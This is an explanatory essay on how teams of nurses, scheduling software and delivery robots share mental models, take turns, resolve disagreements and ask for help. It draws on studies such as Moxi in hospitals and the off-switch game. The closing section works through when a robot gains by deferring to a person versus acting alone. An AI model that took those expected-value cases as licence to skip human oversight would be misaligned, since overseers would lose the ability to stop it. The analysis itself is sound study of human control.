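# How teams of people, AI systems and robots share understanding, take turns, settle disagreements and ask for help

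## What a team of people, AI systems and robots has to coordinate

Human-AI teaming is the study and design of groups in which people work with software agents and robots towards a goal that none of them would reach as well alone. Its ideas come mostly from older work on human teams, including field research on military crews since the 1950s. Much of its vocabulary comes from the linguist Herbert Clark's account of what people do when they talk or act together. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 studies with human participants and describes an arrangement in which people and agents pursue shared goals, divide responsibilities and keep negotiating as they work.

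### A ward with one lift

A nurse, a scheduling program and two delivery robots might share the work of a hospital ward on a busy morning, with a single lift to the rest of the building. The program proposes which patient should go to which bed, and in what order. One robot brings infusions up from the pharmacy and the other takes blood samples down to the laboratory.

The ward is invented, but its parts are real. Gombolay and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, tested a robot that assisted the coordinating nurses on a labour and delivery floor. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a robot that carries infusions for four departments at once along preprogrammed routes, at two metres per second. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* covers the use of Moxi, a 300-pound, one-armed delivery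 robot, at two Seattle-area hospitals that have since got rid of it.

Start with what each member has to know. Nurses at one of those hospitals, Good Samaritan, noticed that Moxi got lost between floors. They feared that blood might not reach the laboratory in time to be usable, so they did not give it blood to carry. They had formed a mental model of the robot, that is, an internal picture of how something works, which a person or a machine uses to explain it and predict it. Theirs rested on what they had seen in the corridors, and the maker's count of 1.3 million completed tasks did little to change it. When the members of a team hold pictures of the task and of one another that are compatible enough for each to predict what the others need and will do, they have a shared mental model. (What such a model has to contain is a question for theory.)

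Common ground is what the parties know and know that the others know. Suppose the program moves a patient's scan forward by an hour and the new time appears on the ward's screen while the nurse is at a bedside. Anyone can read it, but the program has no way to detect whether the nurse has, so the new time is not yet common ground. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes the same problem in an Army exercise. A critical event appeared on the shared display, and the brigade commander called one of his staff about it because the system didn't show him whether that person had noticed. When people do have common ground, they can communicate with very little, and the National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* gives the example of a nod.

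The team also has to coordinate who speaks or moves when. A turn is a stretch of speech or action during which one member holds the floor or the shared workspace. A short signal such as "mhm", which shows attention without claiming the turn, is a backchannel. On a hospital ward, a badly timed turn can interrupt a nurse's work. *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* cites rates of 0.4 to 13.9 interruptions an hour for nurses. Laurel Riek, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, says interruptions in emergency departments can come as often as every six minutes, with a greater risk of error. A robot that speaks up whenever it has something to report adds to these interruptions. Turn-taking can also fail when people and robots move through a shared space. A nurse at Tacoma General told Proof News that the robot Moxi had followed a colleague into a lift and wedged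 her into a corner. The colleague had to ride up to the robot's floor, wait for it to leave and go back down.

Team members can also be well informed and still have different goals. The nurse reaches the lift with a patient in a bed, and the robot is already waiting there with samples that will not keep. This is a goal conflict, in which a person and a robot have goals that cannot both be met. Talking may help to settle the conflict but will not remove it. Klein and colleagues ask for agents that can negotiate over goals, which requires at least that an agent can represent, convey and change its goals. A robot whose only goal is the next stop on its route has nothing to offer in a negotiation. A more capable robot might yield, explain why it should go first, or refuse, which means openly declining an instruction. Some disagreements are not goal conflicts. If the program and the nurse differ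 over which patient to move first, they may have the same goal but different information.

A help request is a robot's question to a person or another robot when it is unsure what to do or cannot do it. Moxi often asked for help at lift buttons. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive-care nurse at Good Samaritan, recalled that it eventually needed a human handler to go round with it, which largely defeated the purpose of using a robot. Automation can also fail by not alerting people soon enough. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without any sign to the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct, so the pilots take over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but they expect such an alarm to go off too early or too late in practice. A robot does better with a reliable measure of its own uncertainty. Engineers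 get this measure through calibration, adjusting the system's stated confidence on examples with known answers until it matches how often the system is right. The robot can then work out a prediction set, the list of options it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate, and ask for help when the list is too long to act on.

A robot that asks a person for help also needs a fallback in case nobody answers. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a system from Fong's 2001 thesis work in which a robot asked a person questions such as "Can I drive through?" and decided for itself if no answer came in time. That seems reasonable for a robot driving among rocks, but it is much harder to defend for one working at a patient's bedside.

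Deference means leaving a decision to a person although the machine could make it, and a machine should defer on some decisions even when it is confident. For example, two patients might need the only bed with a heart monitor. A program can rank them in a second, and the ranking may be sound, but Wang and colleagues hold that agents must pass complex or ambiguous decisions to human experts. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) finds general agreement in the literature that a person should be in charge of the team, partly because people carry the legal and moral responsibility and partly because they work better when they stay engaged. Meaningful human control is a related requirement that the machine's behavior respond to human reasons and that someone be able to trace it to a person who understood it. The need for deference is easier to miss in small decisions. Nurses in *An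 Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* worried that frail patients might drop or spill medication while taking it from the robot. The robot's job is to drive to the bedside, but the nurse should decide whether a particular patient should reach into the compartment.

### What makes the group a team

The standard definition of a team is two or more members with common goals, roles and interdependence. The National Academies point out that a soldier's helmet and map are therefore not teammates, however much he relies on them. People who each report separately to the same officer and get separate orders back are not a team either. On the ward, the common goal is timely treatment, but roles can be less straightforward. In *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 studies of robots in hospitals and found six in which the robots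 had complicated who was responsible for what.

Interdependence is the most important part of the definition. Johnson and colleagues define it as the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity, and they divide the dependencies into hard and soft. A hard dependency arises when a member lacks something the job requires. For example, a robot that cannot work the lift buttons needs somebody who can. A soft dependency is an opportunity to do better. The nurse could walk the samples down herself but saves the trip if the robot goes, and a robot that finds a corridor blocked could warn the other one. Johnson and colleagues suspect, from their own observations, that how teams handle soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones.

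They also notice that one dependency creates another. A blind person needs a guide dog to find the way, and the dog then needs direction. Delivery robots on a ward likewise take over the carrying but create new work, because they need to be loaded, charged and rescued. Riek told Proof News that health workers inevitably end up babysitting the machine, and nurses in the *Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* study said it was simpler to take an item to the patient than to fetch it, load it and send the robot off.

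Some researchers would drop the word "team". Shneiderman (2021) argues that it promises users a companion that designers cannot deliver, and he prefers terms like "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the machine serves a person's goals. The National Academies study replies that team members need not be equals, and that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals. Both sides want the person in charge, and the study acknowledged in 2022 that the AI systems of the day fell well short of a good teammate. The word "team" is still useful because it draws attention to interdependence. Even a robot that follows a fixed route and adjusts to nobody, which hardly anyone would call a teammate, has to share the lift with others.

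### Advice and action

*Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019) uses "agent" for any intelligent system with some control over its own actions, whether software or hardware, and reserves "robot" for an agent with a body. The distinction matters because mistakes have different consequences when an agent has a body.

If the scheduling program recommends the wrong bed, the nurse can reject the recommendation before it affects a patient, and she loses only the time she spent checking. This safeguard works only if she checks. Gombolay and colleagues varied the quality of recommendations during an experiment, and people seemed to adjust their reliance more appropriately when the advice came from a physical robot. If a robot moving through the ward makes an error, nobody can reject it before it takes effect. When Moxi rolled into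 the lift, the nurse in the corner had no chance to refuse the move first.

Delay also affects advisory programs and robots differently. If advice comes late, the nurse can usually go ahead on her own judgement. A robot that stops to wait for instructions is still standing in the corridor, and its cargo keeps ageing. At Good Samaritan, a late delivery would have meant discarding the blood and running the samples again while critically ill patients waited. So a robot has to signal before it moves and needs somewhere harmless to wait, while an advisory program can often show its advice only when somebody looks at the screen. An advisory program can easily end up controlling robots, though. If the scheduling program is connected to the robots' job queue, its recommendations move the robots without a person deciding whether to follow them.

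### Observability, predictability and directability

Researchers have proposed several lists of what joint work requires of its members. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named observability and directability as two characteristics that designers must build into automation from the start. Two years later, Klein and colleagues listed four requirements for joint activity, which they define as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other. The requirements are an agreement to work together (the "Basic Compact"), mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground. Johnson and colleagues chose observability, predictability and directability as requirements that an engineer can turn into displays and control code.

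The four requirements do not map neatly onto the three. For Johnson and colleagues, the dependencies between members determine what the common ground has to contain. The Basic Compact remains mainly as one kind of prior agreement that makes behaviour predictable, which loses part of its original meaning. It was a commitment that the parties had to keep renewing, and it included a duty to signal before dropping out of the work.

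Observability means that members make the relevant parts of their status visible, along with what they know about the team, the task and the surroundings, and can read such signals from each other. Poor observability is a long-standing problem for airline pilots, whose flight management systems sometimes leave them wondering what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. On the ward, a robot stuck on the second floor should show that it is stuck, and it should also detect that the nurse is busy with a patient.

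Predictability means that a member's actions are regular enough for others to plan around, and that the member considers others' likely actions when planning its own. Klein and colleagues saw a trade-off, because an agent that adapts to its users becomes harder for them to predict. For example, a delivery robot that finds a faster route every week may deliver sooner but be harder for the people around it to anticipate. It is also easy to neglect the need for a member to consider what others will do. The National Academies describe an experiment in which software served as one member of a three-member crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. It could communicate with its human teammates in restricted language, but it did not anticipate what information they would need. They had to ask for it, which delayed the processing of targets, and they gradually adopted the software's habits until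 coordination broke down across the whole crew.

Directability is the ability of team members to change what others are doing and to have their own actions changed in turn. They can do this through orders, suggestions or warnings. The nurse directs the robot when she sends it away from the lift, and the robot tries to direct her when it announces that its samples are about to expire. Four of the 40 studies that Rasmussen and colleagues reviewed reported a loss of control among hospital staff, who found the robots unpredictable and disliked depending on them.

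Johnson and colleagues tell designers to aim for enough of each property to support the dependencies they have chosen, and warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Every signal takes somebody's time and attention. The case for the three requirements is mostly a design argument, supported by field reports. In one report, by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), a science team could not sort out problems with a distant robot because it could not see the robot carrying out commands in the desert. That fits the argument well, but a field study cannot separate the effect of poor observability from the job's other difficulties.

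### Kinds of evidence

Formal theory can prove what follows from a definition, for instance that a yielding rule never leaves two robots waiting for each other, but it cannot prove that people behave as the definition assumes. Tests on recorded or simulated data give exact error rates and are easy to repeat, but a recorded conversation does not change in response to what the system does. Laboratory experiments are the best source of evidence on cause and effect because a researcher can change one thing and hold the rest steady, usually in a short task with volunteers. Frank Sup, who set out to observe inpatient nurses at work, holds that no laboratory can replicate the complexity and unpredictability of health care. In scenario studies, people judge a situation on paper or in simulation. This lets researchers study decisions that they could not ethically stage with real patients, but what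 people say a robot should do is weak evidence of what they would accept from one in practice. Observing systems in use can reveal things that nobody thought to test. In a study summarised in *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, Mutlu and Forlizzi followed a delivery robot on an obstetrics unit and an acute medical ward. They found clear differences in how staff received it, and staff on the medical ward hardly tolerated it. The interruptions to daily work are a plausible reason, but the two wards differ in many ways, and observation alone cannot show which difference mattered.

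## Theories of what a shared mental model contains and how a robot can hold one

The psychologists Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed the shared mental model in 1993 as a way to study how teams train. They hypothesized that people who have such a model can meet a colleague's needs before the colleague asks. Lim and Klein (2006) point out that this matters most when events leave no time to talk, because team members can then predict each other only from what they already know.

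### Four kinds of knowledge

Cannon-Bowers and her colleagues thought a team was most likely to be effective if its members shared four models. The equipment model covers how the machines work, how to operate them and how they tend to fail. A nurse who knows that the delivery robot cannot press a lift button holds part of this model. The task model covers procedures, strategies and likely complications, such as which samples spoil first. The team model covers the skills, habits and preferences of the particular people or robots on the team. The team interaction model covers roles and communication, such as who frees a stuck robot and whether to reach that person by phone or through the ward's screen.

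Later researchers usually merge the four models into a task model and a team model. Keeping all four is still useful to anyone programming a robot, because the facts in them go out of date at different speeds. A lift's weight limit may stay the same for years, while a nurse can go from free to overloaded in a minute.

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, distinguishes a mental model from situation awareness, which is knowledge of the present moment. A mental model is long-term, and a person can "run" it to make predictions. For example, a person's mental model might include the fact that the lift is always slow at breakfast, while their situation awareness might include the fact that it is on the third floor right now. Common ground overlaps with both. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) divides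 common ground into what the parties can assume at the outset, what has since happened openly between them, and the current state of the work. Wray and colleagues say that in a well-trained military team, the initial assumptions amount to a shared mental model.

### Agreement and accuracy

Team members can share a mental model that is wrong, as the psychologist Nancy Cooke pointed out in 2000 in work on measuring team knowledge. The 2022 review still treats that work as the best guide to the subject. Researchers usually reduce each member's model to answers to a list of questions. Similarity is the fraction of questions that two members answer alike, and accuracy is the fraction that each member gets right, averaged over the team. The table gives invented answers for a nurse and a robot on the day shift and another nurse and robot on the night shift.

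| Question | Correct answer | Day nurse | Day robot | Night nurse | Night robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do blood samples go? | Hatch B | Hatch A | Hatch A | Hatch B | Hatch A |
| Where does the robot wait for the lift? | Alcove | Doorway | Doorway | Alcove | Doorway |
| Who unlocks the robot's compartment? | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| How long do the samples keep? | One hour | Two hours | Two hours | Two hours | One hour |
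| Who frees a stuck robot? | Porter | Pharmacist | Pharmacist | Pharmacist | Porter |

The day pair agree on all five questions (100% similarity), but each gets only one right (20% accuracy). The night pair agree on one question (20% similarity), and each gets three right (60% accuracy). A pair who agree on every question can have any level of accuracy, although a pair who both answer every question correctly must agree if each question has a single right answer.

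The day pair will coordinate smoothly but send the blood to the wrong hatch. The night pair will get in each other's way, but between them they have all five correct answers. One of the measures on Cooke's list, knowledge distribution, measures this by counting the important facts that at least one member knows. The night pair's disagreements also give them a chance to notice that something is wrong, while the day pair have no reason to ask each other anything.

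Team members specialize, so a nurse isn't expected to know the robot's battery chemistry. Cooke therefore also proposed testing members only on their own role, or only on their teammates' roles. In a study whose participants ranged from avionics troubleshooters to undergraduates, she found that team members often learned more about each other's roles over time, and that performance rose with this knowledge.

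Some researchers leave accuracy out of the definition of a shared mental model. Jonker and colleagues define it by the questions that can be answered from two models and how far the answers agree. Agreement is enough for some conventions, such as which side of a corridor to pass on, but a team delivering blood must also be right about where it has to go. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, Lim and Klein found that teams performed better when their members had more similar models of the task and of the team, and when their task models were more accurate. These are correlations, and working well together might lead a team to think alike.

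### A logical framework for robots

A robot needs its version of these models in a form that software can search and change. Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams published a framework for this in 2017, which Gervits, Fong and Scheutz (2018), in *Shared Mental Models to Support Distributed Human-Robot Teaming in Space*, call the first to integrate the logic with the computation. (Scheutz worked on both.) The robot stores statements such as BELIEVES(nurse, hatch A is open). "Belief" here means no more than an entry recording what someone takes to be true. The framework has five sets of statements:

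- what each member can do, can perceive and tends to do;
- what each member currently knows, believes, aims at and is working on, along with states such as fatigue and workload;
- what members must do and may do, including who can give orders to whom;
- what each activity and piece of equipment involves, for instance what must be true before an activity starts and what will be true once it ends;
- what each role requires in goals, equipment, abilities and duties.

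Rules then add and remove entries. If a robot perceives a colleague at a location, it comes to believe that the colleague is there. It also believes what it hears team members say, because the framework assumes that teammates are truthful. If one member proposes a goal and another accepts, both believe that the second member now has that goal.

Suppose robot 1 is downstairs by the laboratory and robot 2 is on the ward next to the nurse, who is labelling blood samples. The laboratory normally takes samples at hatch A, but this morning it has closed hatch A and opened hatch B.

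1. At eight o'clock both robots have the same entries: hatch A is open, the nurse believes that it is open, robot 2 has the goal of delivering the samples there, and robot 2 must inform the nurse if the hatch closes.
2. At ten past eight robot 1 drives past the laboratory and its camera picks up the closed shutter and a sign for hatch B. The perception rule adds both facts to robot 1's record.
3. The robots synchronise their records and find a contradiction over hatch A. One simple method is to keep the entry with the later time stamp. Robot 2 now has the right information without having been near the laboratory.
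4. The entry about the nurse stays as it was, because neither robot has any evidence that she knows. Hers is the outdated belief.
5. Robot 2 has a duty to inform her of the closure, and the closure is now a fact. A rule turns this combination into an intention that she should know it, and the dialogue software turns the intention into a sentence: hatch A has closed, so the samples will go to hatch B.
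6. The nurse says "fine", and both robots change the entry about her belief.

The rule in step 5 depends on the closure, regardless of what the nurse believes. To avoid redundant announcements, a designer would add a check that her recorded belief is still the old one. The robot can also detect a mismatch from what a person says. Briggs and Scheutz (2011), in *Facilitating Mental Modeling in Collaborative Human-Robot Interaction through Adverbial Cues*, developed an algorithm that uses adverbs to infer a speaker's beliefs. If the nurse asks whether hatch A is still busy, "still" implies that she thinks it is open.

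The single store also saves a lot of record-keeping. Scheutz and his co-authors give the example of a group of people who learn that a room has collapsed. Each person must remember the collapse, that the others know about it, and who knows that the others know. For a group of three, this comes to nine entries per person and 27 in all. Robots with a common store need only one entry, plus a note of anyone who has not heard.

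But a common store makes robots agree without making them correct. The day pair agreed on everything and still got four out of five answers wrong. If dirt on robot 1's camera makes an open hatch look closed, synchronising spreads the mistake to robot 2 within seconds and leaves no contradiction for anyone to notice. Old procedures cause similar trouble. Wray and colleagues describe an air-defence agent that still follows earlier doctrine and sends an aircraft to identify every potential threat, after the human operator has been told to ignore some of them under new tactics. They propose that an agent keep separate models of what it believes, what its teammate probably believes, and what it takes to be common ground, so that disagreements would stay visible.

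Robots also lose contact with each other and with people. Gervits and colleagues applied the framework to two free-flying robots on a spacecraft and an operator on the ground. When the radio link drops, a robot queues its report and sends it once the signal returns. When no message can get through, a robot can plan around what a person probably believes. In one of the framework's examples, a rescuer needs a medical kit and two robots each have one. The rescuer is sure to think of robot 2 as a carrier but may not think of robot 1. Robot 1 is closer, but it predicts that the rescuer will head for robot 2. So robot 2 goes to meet the rescuer, and robot 1 takes over robot 2's errand.

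By 2017 nobody had built the complete framework, but parts of it ran on real robots, including the rules for beliefs and instructions. In their trial with human operators, Gervits and colleagues programmed simulated robots to behave as if they had a shared knowledge base.

### Inferring beliefs from actions

The entry about the nurse's belief is the weak point, because people do not say most of what they believe. In *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021) tried to infer people's beliefs from their actions. Their main example is from heart surgery. Once the patient is off the bypass machine, a resident anaesthetist gives protamine in small doses over five to ten minutes to reverse the blood thinner heparin. Heparin is always given all at once, so an inexperienced resident may assume that protamine is too. A single large dose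 of protamine can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a sterile drape between the surgeon and the resident hides the mistake. In one published case, a resident made this mistake despite a senior anaesthetist's oversight.

The software starts with a probability for each plan that a team member might have in mind. It also has a policy for each member, which gives the chance of each action in each situation under each plan. It then multiplies:

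P(plan | actions) ∝ P(plan) × P(action 1 | situation 1, plan) × P(action 2 | situation 2, plan) × …

It does this for every member and picks the most probable plan for each. If the plans differ, it reports a misalignment.

Suppose a resident with the right plan speaks to the surgeon in 60% of the steps before the protamine, and one with the wrong plan in 30%. The software starts at 50% for each plan, and the resident stays silent for one step. Multiplying each plan's probability by its chance of silence gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the wrong plan and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the right one. The probability of the wrong plan therefore rises to 0.35 / 0.55, or about 64%. A second silent step raises it to 75%, and a question from the resident then lowers it to 60%. The surgeon expects small doses, so the software would report a misalignment after any of these three steps.

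Seo and colleagues simulated 300 operations, and in 155 of them the resident had the wrong plan. When the surgeon asked for protamine, before any harm was done, the software caught 119 of the 155, or 76.8%. Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations where nothing was wrong. The researchers argue that false alarms matter less when a life is at stake. That is fair for a single operation, but a team that hears a false alarm in nearly half of its safe operations will probably stop listening. Real residents presumably have the wrong plan much less than half the time. If the invented example starts at 5% instead of 50%, two silent steps raise the probability only to 14%, so the software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real errors.

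In their other simulation, a circulating nurse fetched either sutures or a scalpel for a scrub nurse. The software could detect that the scrub nurse had asked for something but not what, so it had to infer both nurses' understanding from their movements. It detected 75.9% of misunderstandings from seven steps of activity and 98.5% from the full sequence. By the end of the sequence, though, the circulating nurse may already have brought the wrong item.

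These figures show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. Seo and colleagues generated the data from the same policies they gave the software, and the software could observe every action. They acknowledge that both conditions are hard to meet in an operating theatre. Their method also assumes that what a person has in mind stays fixed throughout the task, so it could not represent a nurse who learns halfway through the morning that hatch A has closed.

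### Team cognition as interaction

Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2013), in *Interactive team cognition*, reject the starting point of all this work, although Cooke herself had catalogued the ways to measure stored knowledge. They argue that team cognition is an activity, not a property or a product, that researchers should measure it at the level of the team, and that it is inseparable from its context. On this view, a team thinks when its members ask, tell, correct and interrupt each other.

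The night pair in the table have a very low similarity score, but they may do very well if the nurse and the robot check with each other before each delivery. A researcher who follows Cooke and colleagues would close hatch A without warning and record who told whom and how long the samples took to reach hatch B, rather than use a questionnaire. This test could catch failures that a quiz on the task would miss, such as that of the software crew member in the remotely piloted aircraft experiment, which never sent information unprompted.

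The dispute is partly about what counts as "cognition", but the two theories also make different predictions. Suppose a nurse from another ward replaces the night nurse and would give the same answers to every question about task and equipment. If the team's performance depends mainly on stored knowledge, it should drop little, but if it depends mainly on interaction, the new pair should do worse until they have rebuilt their routines. A defender of shared mental models could reply that the routines are knowledge too, since the interaction model of 1993 already covers who tells whom and how. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the two theories hard to tell apart by experiment.

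Cooke had earlier suggested a halfway position, which is to give the questionnaire to the team as a group, so that its members have to agree on each answer and their usual leadership and arguments affect the result. The 2022 review found that hardly anyone had done this in the 18 years since. The practical lesson for a robot's designers is to test it with the people it will work with, because inspecting its records will not show whether it speaks up at a useful moment.

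### Teammate or tool

Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and human teams will reject them. The logical framework partly answers the objection about mental models, if a teammate needs only good predictions from such a model. It does much less to answer the objection about a sense of self. The robots in its examples store facts about themselves in the same form as facts about everyone else, which lets a robot answer when asked where it is going but doesn't give it a stake in whether the samples arrive.

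Whether people will reject robots is an empirical question, and an older experiment tested a related one. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) studied 56 people and reported that those who were told they and a computer depended on each other affiliated with it. The two papers, which share an author, are compatible, because people may readily feel that they are on a team with a machine that cannot do its share of the teamwork.

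That readiness worries critics of the word "teammate". Shneiderman (2021) calls the stock picture of a human hand shaking a robot's hand archaic and misguided, and objects to the idea that machines could replace human responsibility. In a book extract published in *Hitting the Books*, he asks whether users can keep the control they have over a remotely operated device and still get the helpfulness that "teammate" suggests. His model for a hospital robot is the da Vinci surgical system. In his lecture slides, he quotes its maker's statement that the surgeon performs the operation, using instruments that he or she guides.

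In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) call the debate over whether a machine is a tool or a teammate "quite sterile". They propose the sidekick instead, a machine that does some of the work, learns its user's preferences, anticipates needs and stays out of the way. Two of the three work for Aptima, which has trademarked the word "sidekick". The paper describes prototypes for intelligence analysts, aircraft mechanics and missile-defence analysts, but no experiment that compares the sidekick with designs based on other metaphors. It also considers only one person with one machine, so it doesn't cover a ward with two robots.

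Whether a robot is called a tool, a teammate or a sidekick affects how designers spend their effort, and one theory links the choice of word to how people react when a robot opposes them. If the robot is a tool, the nurse mainly needs an accurate model of it, so its designers will work on plain behaviour, visible status and an obvious way to stop it. If it is a teammate or a sidekick, it also needs a model of her. When hatch A closes, a tool might show the new destination on its display, which she would miss if she did not look. A teammate would tell her because its records show that she does not know, but it would stay silent if they wrongly showed that she did.

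## Formal rules for when a robot should yield, explain or refuse

A robot that tells the nurse about a closed hatch prevents one kind of disagreement. The right response to those that still arise depends on their cause. The table sorts them by cause, using the example of the robot that takes blood samples from the ward to the laboratory.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
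| Different facts | The nurse thinks the lift works, and the robot has found it out of order | Explain, or accept a correction |
| Different predictions | The nurse expects a ten-minute wait for the lift, and the robot expects three | Compare estimates and the evidence for them |
| Different goals | The nurse needs the lift for a patient, and the robot needs it for the samples | Yield, or ask who should go first |
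| An instruction that the robot cannot or should not follow | The nurse tells the robot to push through a crowded doorway | Refuse and give the reason |

The right remedy depends on the cause of the conflict. If the robot yields to a nurse who doesn't know that the lift is broken, the samples stay where they are. If it explains its deadline to a nurse whose patient is bleeding, it only delays her. Checking the facts first makes sense because an apparent conflict of goals may disappear once both sides have the same information.

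### Different facts

A planning program works from a model of the starting conditions, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and uses in time or other resources. A plan that uses the fewest resources in the robot's model may look wasteful or impossible in the person's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as a way to reconcile the two models. The robot searches for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make its plan the best one available. It may leave out other differences between the models, but every correction it gives must match its own model.

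Suppose the nurse sees the robot set off down the ramp, which takes eight minutes. She knows the main lift takes three minutes and the service lift five. The robot's model differs from hers on three points: the main lift is out of order, a theatre patient has the service lift until nine, and the laboratory has moved its collection point to hatch B.

The robot first looks for a single correction that would be enough. If it mentions only the main lift or only the service lift, she will expect it to take the other one. The news about the hatch doesn't affect the choice of route. So the robot tries pairs and finds that the two facts about the lifts make the ramp the quickest remaining route. It tells her those two facts and leaves out the hatch.

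The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a one-armed robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the body, so one action meets both requirements. A person who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm, and she only needs to be told that moving requires a tucked arm. But if she later learns that moving also requires a crouch, she will expect a separate crouching action and the plan will puzzle her again. If the robot instead explains that moving requires a crouch and that tucking the arm produces one, no further fact about the robot can undo the explanation.

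The search can be slow. In a standard test problem about stacking blocks, Chakraborti and colleagues removed parts of the person's model at random and timed the search for the shortest explanation. With three differences between the models, the four test cases took between 2 and 19 seconds. With ten differences, they took between 48 seconds and nearly two hours. The explanations were short, with two or three corrections out of ten. In a logistics problem, though, the shortest explanation contained four or all five of the five differences, so the search spared the listener at most one correction.

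These tests had no human listeners. The method assumes that the robot already has the person's model, in the same format as its own, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the software can. But a robot usually has to guess what a person believes, as the earlier example of the anaesthetist showed. Several explanations may also share the minimum length, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value some of them more than others.

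A robot has two other options. It can switch to a less efficient plan that the person would expect, which spares her the explanation, or it can let her ask for one. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the person's question into an extra constraint on the planner. If the nurse asks why the robot isn't using the service lift, the software can plan again with that lift made compulsory and show her the delay. Letting her ask suits a busy ward better, since the robot needn't guess what she has misunderstood.

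Model reconciliation also always moves the person towards the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the person to dispute an explanation and correct the robot, but their algorithm doesn't cover that exchange. If an engineer has just repaired the lift, for example, the nurse is right and the robot's model needs correcting.

### Different predictions

Two members of a team can agree on the facts they have discussed and still expect different things. Suppose a scheduling program and a nurse both start with a 50% estimate that a bed will be free by noon. The program then reads test results that are four times as likely if the patient in the bed is going home today, which raises its estimate to 80%. The nurse hears something from the patient's family that is twice as likely if he is staying, which lowers the nurse's estimate to 33%. They should combine the evidence rather than average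 the estimates. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply: 4 × ½ = 2, or two to one that the bed will be free. That is 67%, while the average is only 57%. Each can work this out from the other's estimate without being told the evidence, because they can infer its strength from how far the estimate moved from 50%.

The classic result on such exchanges is Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976. As *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states it, two people who start from the same correct probabilities and reason by the rules of probability must hold the same estimate once their estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge is a strict form of common ground in which each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. If they keep disagreeing, at least one of these conditions has not been met. On a ward, several will fail at once, since no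 nurse has a complete set of starting probabilities.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* drops the assumption of this ideal reasoner and requires only that each side's predictions be calibrated, which is easier to check against a record of past predictions. Two parties with calibrated predictions can still reach agreement without having pooled everything they know. It is safer for the program to give its main reason along with its number, so that the nurse can tell whether the program has information about the family.

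### Different goals and the off-switch game

The robot at the lift knows that its samples are ageing but may not know how urgently the nurse's patient has to move. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version of the robot's choice. In it, a robot aims to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

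Suppose going first is worth +10 to the nurse with probability 0.6, because her patient can wait and the blood cannot. With probability 0.4 it is worth −10, because the patient cannot wait. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it defers to a nurse who always judges rightly, she lets it go in the good case and stops it in the bad one:

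0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring gains 4 because it avoids the loss of 10 in the 40% of cases where the robot would have been wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad.

Now let the nurse make the wrong choice with probability p in either case. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, and deferring is worth

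0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 + 0.4 × p × (−10) = 6 − 10p.

Deferring beats acting alone when 6 − 10p is greater than 2, which means p must be below 0.4, the same as the robot's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

Asking also interrupts the nurse and takes time. If this reduces the value of deferring by c, that value becomes 6 − 10p − c, and the limit on p falls to 0.4 − c/10. When c is 1, the robot should ask only if the nurse errs less than 30% of the time. When c is 4, the robot gains nothing by asking, even if the nurse never errs.

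If the possible loss is larger, so that going first at the wrong moment is worth −100, acting alone has an expected value of −34 and the robot does better to stay where it is. Deferring is worth 6 − 46p before subtracting the penalty for asking, where p is the nurse's error rate, so it is better than staying put only if the nurse errs less than about 13% of the time. A robot that faces a serious risk and an unreliable judge should therefore neither act nor ask, as long as it has somewhere harmless to wait.

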